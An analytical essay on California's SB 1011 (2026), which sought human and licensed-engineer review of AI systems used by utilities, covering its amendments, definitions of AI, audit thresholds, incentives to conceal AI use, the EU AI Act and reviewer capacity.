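The May papers of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists show the original wording as struck-out text. It defined an automated decision system as a computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. Systems that changed design documents that engineers rely on, rerouted power or adjusted the flow of gas were among those classed as high-risk. A person had to approve every output of a high-risk system before the utility could use it. If the output was an "engineering decision", that person had to be a California-licensed professional engineer.

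Each high-risk system would also have to spend 18 months, or another period set by the regulator, in a staging mode where it could propose changes but not make them. The utility would have to log the model's version, the source of its training data, the reviewer's name, and whether the reviewer approved, changed or rejected the output. If a pipeline design were AI-derived, an auditor could learn from the log who approved what, but not which loads the design assumed.

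The bill defined an engineering decision as one that the state's Professional Engineers Act requires a licensed engineer to make or review. The board's staff thought this matched the usual meaning of the term. But the Act exempts most engineering that public utilities do on their own systems, apart from civil engineering, so the definition might have missed many of the electrical decisions that the bill's supporters wanted engineers to approve.

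The bill also covered far more than AI. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 13 April, found that "high-risk" systems would include automatic reclosers and gas shut-off valves. A recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. Some shut-off valves close when sensors detect an earthquake. Utilities have used such devices for years, and making a valve wait for an engineer's approval during an earthquake would defeat its purpose.

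Because the bill did not exempt equipment already in service, utilities might have had to put working safety devices into staging mode for 18 months. The committee's staff also found that the bill's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents could be looser than existing rules, which already require utilities to report some serious incidents within two working hours, or four hours outside working time.

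### What the amendments removed

The committee's staff proposed a largely new bill, and McNerney agreed to it. The 22 April version would have given the state's Public Utilities Commission until 1 January 2028 to write standards for utilities' use of AI models. Utilities would have had to disclose which models they used and how, and the commission could have banned any model that made the service less safe, affordable or reliable. The new version dropped the requirement for a licensed engineer's approval. It still declared that engineers' professional judgement was essential and that AI should complement it, but that declaration would not have obliged anyone to hire an engineer.

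The April version did try to define a meaningful human review. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists its four criteria. Reviewers needed relevant expertise, enough time, information and data, and the authority to reject an output without suffering for it. They also had to be free of workflows, performance targets or pressures that made rejection impractical.

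The criteria lasted less than a month. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026), dated 4 May, reported that the commission expected to spend about $1.4 million a year on the April version. Ten days later, the committee removed the requirement that reviews meet "specified criteria", saying that more flexibility for the commission would reduce costs. Its new estimate was in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. The marked text of 18 May shows that all four criteria were deleted. Utilities still had to employ enough staff for "meaningful" review, but the commission would decide what counted as meaningful.

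| | 10 February | 22 April | 18 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Automated decision systems | AI models | AI models |
| What a person must approve | Every output of a high-risk system | Three kinds of use, such as acts that could foreseeably injure someone | Uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important |
| Who approves | A licensed engineer for engineering decisions | Staff who meet the four criteria | Staff chosen under rules the commission would write |
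| Testing before use | 18 months, or a period the regulator sets | No fixed period | No fixed period |

The deletion probably saved about half a million dollars a year, very little for a state of some 39 million people. Both estimates covered only the regulator's costs. The utilities would have had to pay the reviewers, and judging by the cost of SB 833, which did include agencies' own staff, that would probably have been the larger expense.

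### Who supported and opposed the bill

Unions, including one that represents engineers and scientists, sponsored SB 1011. The state labour federation argued that small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to wildfires or undetected gas leaks. It also feared that utilities would replace the experienced staff who would notice such errors. McNerney said that AI can hallucinate and that California should not hand the safety of its grid to "unproven, unmonitored algorithms".

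The California Municipal Utilities Association called the first version a "de-facto ban" on automated systems. That was a reasonable description of a bill that covered reclosers, but it fits the later versions less well. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) records the objections that remained in May. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the new definition of an AI model still covered decades-old control systems. The Southern California Public Power Authority complained that every public utility, including those that used no AI, would have to adopt an AI policy.

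The floor analysis also lists the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists among the opponents. But the bill summary in the board's September papers still gives its position as "watch", which the board adopted in March by 11 votes to 1. The board's staff recommended the same position on the April version, and considered the bill's declaration about engineers' judgement consistent with the board's mandate.

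The bill passed three committees, by 13 votes to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2. On 28 May, one day before the deadline for the Senate to pass its own bills, McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The Senate never voted on it. The board's September papers report no further action by the final deadline of 31 August, and the two-year session has since ended, so reviving the idea will require a new bill.

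### Approving designs instead of operations

The strongest objection to SB 1011 was about speed. A recloser acts within seconds, so it cannot wait for a person. But months usually pass between the first design of a pipeline or a roof and the start of construction, so an engineer can review the design without making anything less safe.

SB 1011 defined an engineering decision to cover "design, operation, maintenance, or configuration", so the trouble with including operation also defeated the requirement that an engineer approve designs. A rule limited to designs that people approve before construction would have avoided the problem with reclosers. An engineer would still review the design of a new type of recloser, but not each operation of the device on the line.

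Software that changes after approval needs separate rules. If an AI agent rewrites a valve controller's code every week, each version is a new AI-derived design, and an approval step could delay an urgent repair. A rule could allow emergency changes if an engineer reviews them within a few days and the utility can restore the previous version. SB 1011, as introduced, required that any high-risk system that changed a utility's records be able to restore the earlier ones.

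### Defining AI

The bill's two main definitions would have applied quite differently to design tools. No court interpreted either definition, so the table gives the most likely reading.

| Tool | February: issues a simplified output to assist or replace human judgement | April: infers from its input how to generate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recloser | Covered, according to committee staff | Disputed |
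| Conventional solver | Probably not covered, unless it reports a simple pass or fail | Probably not covered, but "infer" is vague |
| Shape optimiser | Unclear, because a shape is not a score | Probably covered |
| Surrogate that predicts peak stress | Probably covered | Covered |
| Language-model agent that delivers a full set of drawings | Unclear, because the output is not simplified | Covered |

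The February definition thus applied more clearly to a recloser than to an agent that designs a whole substation. Most of its wording came from an existing state law on automated decisions about people, such as who gets housing or credit. The usual output in those cases is a score or recommendation.

The April wording is close to the definition in the European Union's AI Act, and it covers modern design tools much better. Its weak point is the word "infer". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU definition exclude some machine learning that only speeds up traditional physics simulations. That could leave out a surrogate model that replaces a solver, even though a wrong stress value from the surrogate is just as dangerous as one from a chatbot.

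A rule can avoid much of this if it depends on what engineers did with the output. Standards for software tools already work this way, requiring qualification only when nobody verifies what a tool produces. A building authority could likewise require more evidence whenever no engineer has independently calculated the safety-critical dimensions. The requirement would apply whether those dimensions came from a language model, an optimiser or an old spreadsheet.

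### Setting the threshold

A rule needs a threshold, because applying it to every AI-derived door lintel would waste auditors' time. SB 1011 ended with an open description ("high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact") and left the details to the commission. Open wording adapts to new cases, but a designer cannot tell in advance whether it applies. Bavaria's audit rules use numbers instead, such as a 12-metre span. Anyone can apply a number, but a designer can also avoid an audit by shortening a span from 12.1 to 11.9 metres.

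Grading the requirement reduces the incentive to stay just under a limit. If an 11-metre roof needs a check by a colleague and a 13-metre roof needs a check by a separate team, the designer saves less by shortening the span. The threshold should also depend mainly on the consequences of failure, which an authority can estimate from the drawings, for example by counting the people who could be under the roof. The chance of failure is much harder to estimate beforehand, especially for a new kind of design.

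When only part of a design is AI-derived, a rule also has to set how much of the design to audit. Suppose an AI system sized one member of a 200-member roof. Auditing the whole roof would be excessive if that member is a short strut holding up a sign, but sensible if it is an end diagonal, because its failure could bring down the truss and perhaps the trusses next to it. The audit could therefore cover each AI-derived part and everything that would fall if that part failed.

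### Proving that AI was used

A rule that applies only to AI-derived designs gives firms a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose an audit costs a firm $20,000, and the authority has a 5% chance of discovering that a firm concealed AI to avoid one. A firm that cares only about money will be honest if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of the audit:

0.05 × penalty > $20,000, so penalty > $400,000

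Few boards fine engineers that much. If the authority raised the chance of discovery to 25% by inspecting firms' design files at random, a penalty of $80,000 would be enough. The threat of losing a licence is also a strong deterrent, but only if the engineer believes that someone might inspect the files.

The drawings are unlikely to show how the design was made, and NSPE's ethics board treats disclosure to the client as optional unless the contract requires it. The April version of SB 1011 included a duty of disclosure. Such a duty is easier to enforce against utilities than against design firms, because the commission supervises a limited number of large companies and can demand their records. A city's building department receives drawings from many small firms and can't demand records from most of them. Even with the commission's power, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses was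 unsure whether it knew what AI models all the utilities were using.

The cheapest remedy is a declaration next to the engineer's seal, listing the parts whose form, dimensions, calculations or code came from an AI system. A false declaration would then be misconduct, even if the design was sound. A yes-or-no question would be of little use, since many engineers would tick "yes" just because they had used AI to write an email. If audits depended on the consequences of failure rather than on AI use, firms would have much less to gain by lying, and the declaration would mainly help the auditor decide which parts to check.

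### Avoiding two reviews of the same design

SB 1011's incident-reporting rules overlapped with existing ones and may have been weaker. Such overlap can reduce safety if a company follows the newer, looser rule and believes it has complied. The committee's staff raised a similar concern about the bill's first version, which put the California Energy Commission in charge of publicly owned utilities even though the commission had no experience overseeing utility safety.

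An audit rule for AI-derived designs would overlap with independent checks that some structures already require. In Bavaria, an outside engineer checks the design of a school roof, and in Britain, a separate firm checks the design of a bridge with a span over 50 metres. A second audit because AI was involved would cost more and probably find little, unless it covered something the first left out.

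A standard could let an existing audit count if it meets listed conditions, such as separate calculations, based on the brief and drawings, that include the joints and construction stages. Where the audit falls short, the auditor would do only the missing part. If an existing audit checked everything except whether an AI agent had omitted a load case, the auditor might need a day to compare the agent's load list with the brief. The rule should also say which regulator decides whether the conditions are met, so that a firm does not have to satisfy two.

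### Whether the EU AI Act covers design tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift, machine or pressure vessel, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is on a separate list, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

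An AI system that designs a gas pipe normally fits neither description, because it does not become a component of the pipe and the list covers running a gas network but not designing one. The same is true of an agent that redesigns a stent or sizes a truss. The finished product must still meet the ordinary safety rules for pressure equipment, medical devices or buildings, whoever or whatever designed it. An AI system installed to decide when to close the pipe's safety valve could well be high-risk.

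The Act's duties for covered systems resemble several of the proposals for AI-derived designs. Providers must supply technical documentation, and the systems must keep logs automatically. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These oversight conditions are close to the ones California's senators deleted.

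The Act's duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Makers of general-purpose AI models already have separate documentation duties, but these do not require anyone to check a design made with the model. EASA's proposal for aviation also deals mainly with AI in operation. For now, a European engineer who uses AI to design a roof has to look to building law and professional rules.

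### Enough qualified reviewers

Good figures on the supply of auditors are hard to find. One of the few official records of a shortage is a Hawaii bill from January 2026, reproduced in Civil Beat's *SB 3290* (2026). It states that county planning departments have too few licensed engineers and that this contributes to long reviews of building plans. The bill gives no numbers, and because it failed, the statement is its sponsors' view rather than a finding of the legislature.

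The bill also identified a cause that a rule-maker could fix. Checking plans did not count towards the experience that Hawaii requires for an engineering licence. A young engineer who took a job reviewing plans would fall behind friends in private firms, and in Honolulu could not become a supervising engineer without a licence. The bill would have made plan review count. People who have only checked designs may never learn how designers make their mistakes, but a mixture of both kinds of experience would address this.

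California's examination results suggest that a state can add specialists only slowly. In the first half of 2026, 923 candidates passed the main examination for civil engineers, according to the September papers of the engineers' board. The more advanced structural examination has two parts, and candidates must pass both. In the same period, 69 passed the part on vertical loads and 54 passed the part on lateral loads, such as wind and earthquakes. Some of these people will never want to audit designs, and those who do will need years of practice first.

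Enforcing a new rule would add to the board's own work. Its May papers show 401 open investigations at the end of April 2026, up from 339 at the end of June 2025. Its executive officer told members that the enforcement unit had lost a vacant post a couple of years earlier and had to share out the work.

A small increase in work can cause a large increase in delay. Suppose one reviewer handles designs that arrive at random, and each takes two weeks on average, some much less and some much more. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills, a standard formula for queues gives:

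average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × 2 weeks

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 18 weeks |
| 96% | 48 weeks |

If a new rule added a fifth to the work of a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time, the reviewer would be busy 96% of the time, and the average wait would grow from about two months to almost a year. Waits would be shorter if several reviewers shared one queue, which is a reason for small counties to pool their reviewers. But AI also lets designers submit more designs, which would make reviewers even busier.

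Japan's experience in 2007 is a good reason to phase in audits. In the first year, they could cover only the designs whose failure would kill the most people, while the authority trains and approves more auditors. AI checkers could take over the search for missing documents, which Seattle's trial suggests they do fairly well, leaving engineers more time to check loads and joints. Firms in other states or countries could do audits too, if the authority recognises their engineers' qualifications.

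### The safety cost of delay

Delay can cost money, and it can also lead to deaths if the new design is safer than what people use now. The energy committee's staff said the 18 months of staging could have kept utilities from using devices that prevent fires and injuries. The floor analysis adds that, in early results, AI tools for preventing wildfires have reduced the number of fires started by utility equipment.

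A calculation can show when it is worth waiting to test a design before using it. Suppose an AI-derived valve would prevent 4 accidents a year if it works as intended, but there is a probability q that it has a hidden fault that would cause 20 extra accidents before anyone withdrew it. Testing it for 18 months would reveal the fault 80% of the time.

Accidents that testing prevents, on average: 0.8 × 20 × q = 16q

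Accidents that the delay allows, on average: 1.5 × 4 × (1 − q) = 6(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 27%, so the 18-month test saves lives only if the valve is more likely than that to be faulty. A three-month audit that found the same share of faults would allow only 1 accident through delay if the valve was sound, so it would be worthwhile at any q above about 6%. The speed of a check therefore strongly affects whether it improves safety, and hiring more auditors may prevent accidents even if they find no more errors per design.

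The calculation does not justify skipping the audit for every promising design. Most AI-derived designs replace ordinary ones that already work, and building a steel-saving roof truss sooner makes nobody safer. Pupils can use the old gymnasium for another three months, unless the school is replacing it because the roof is unsafe. An authority could audit such urgent cases first and still audit them in full.
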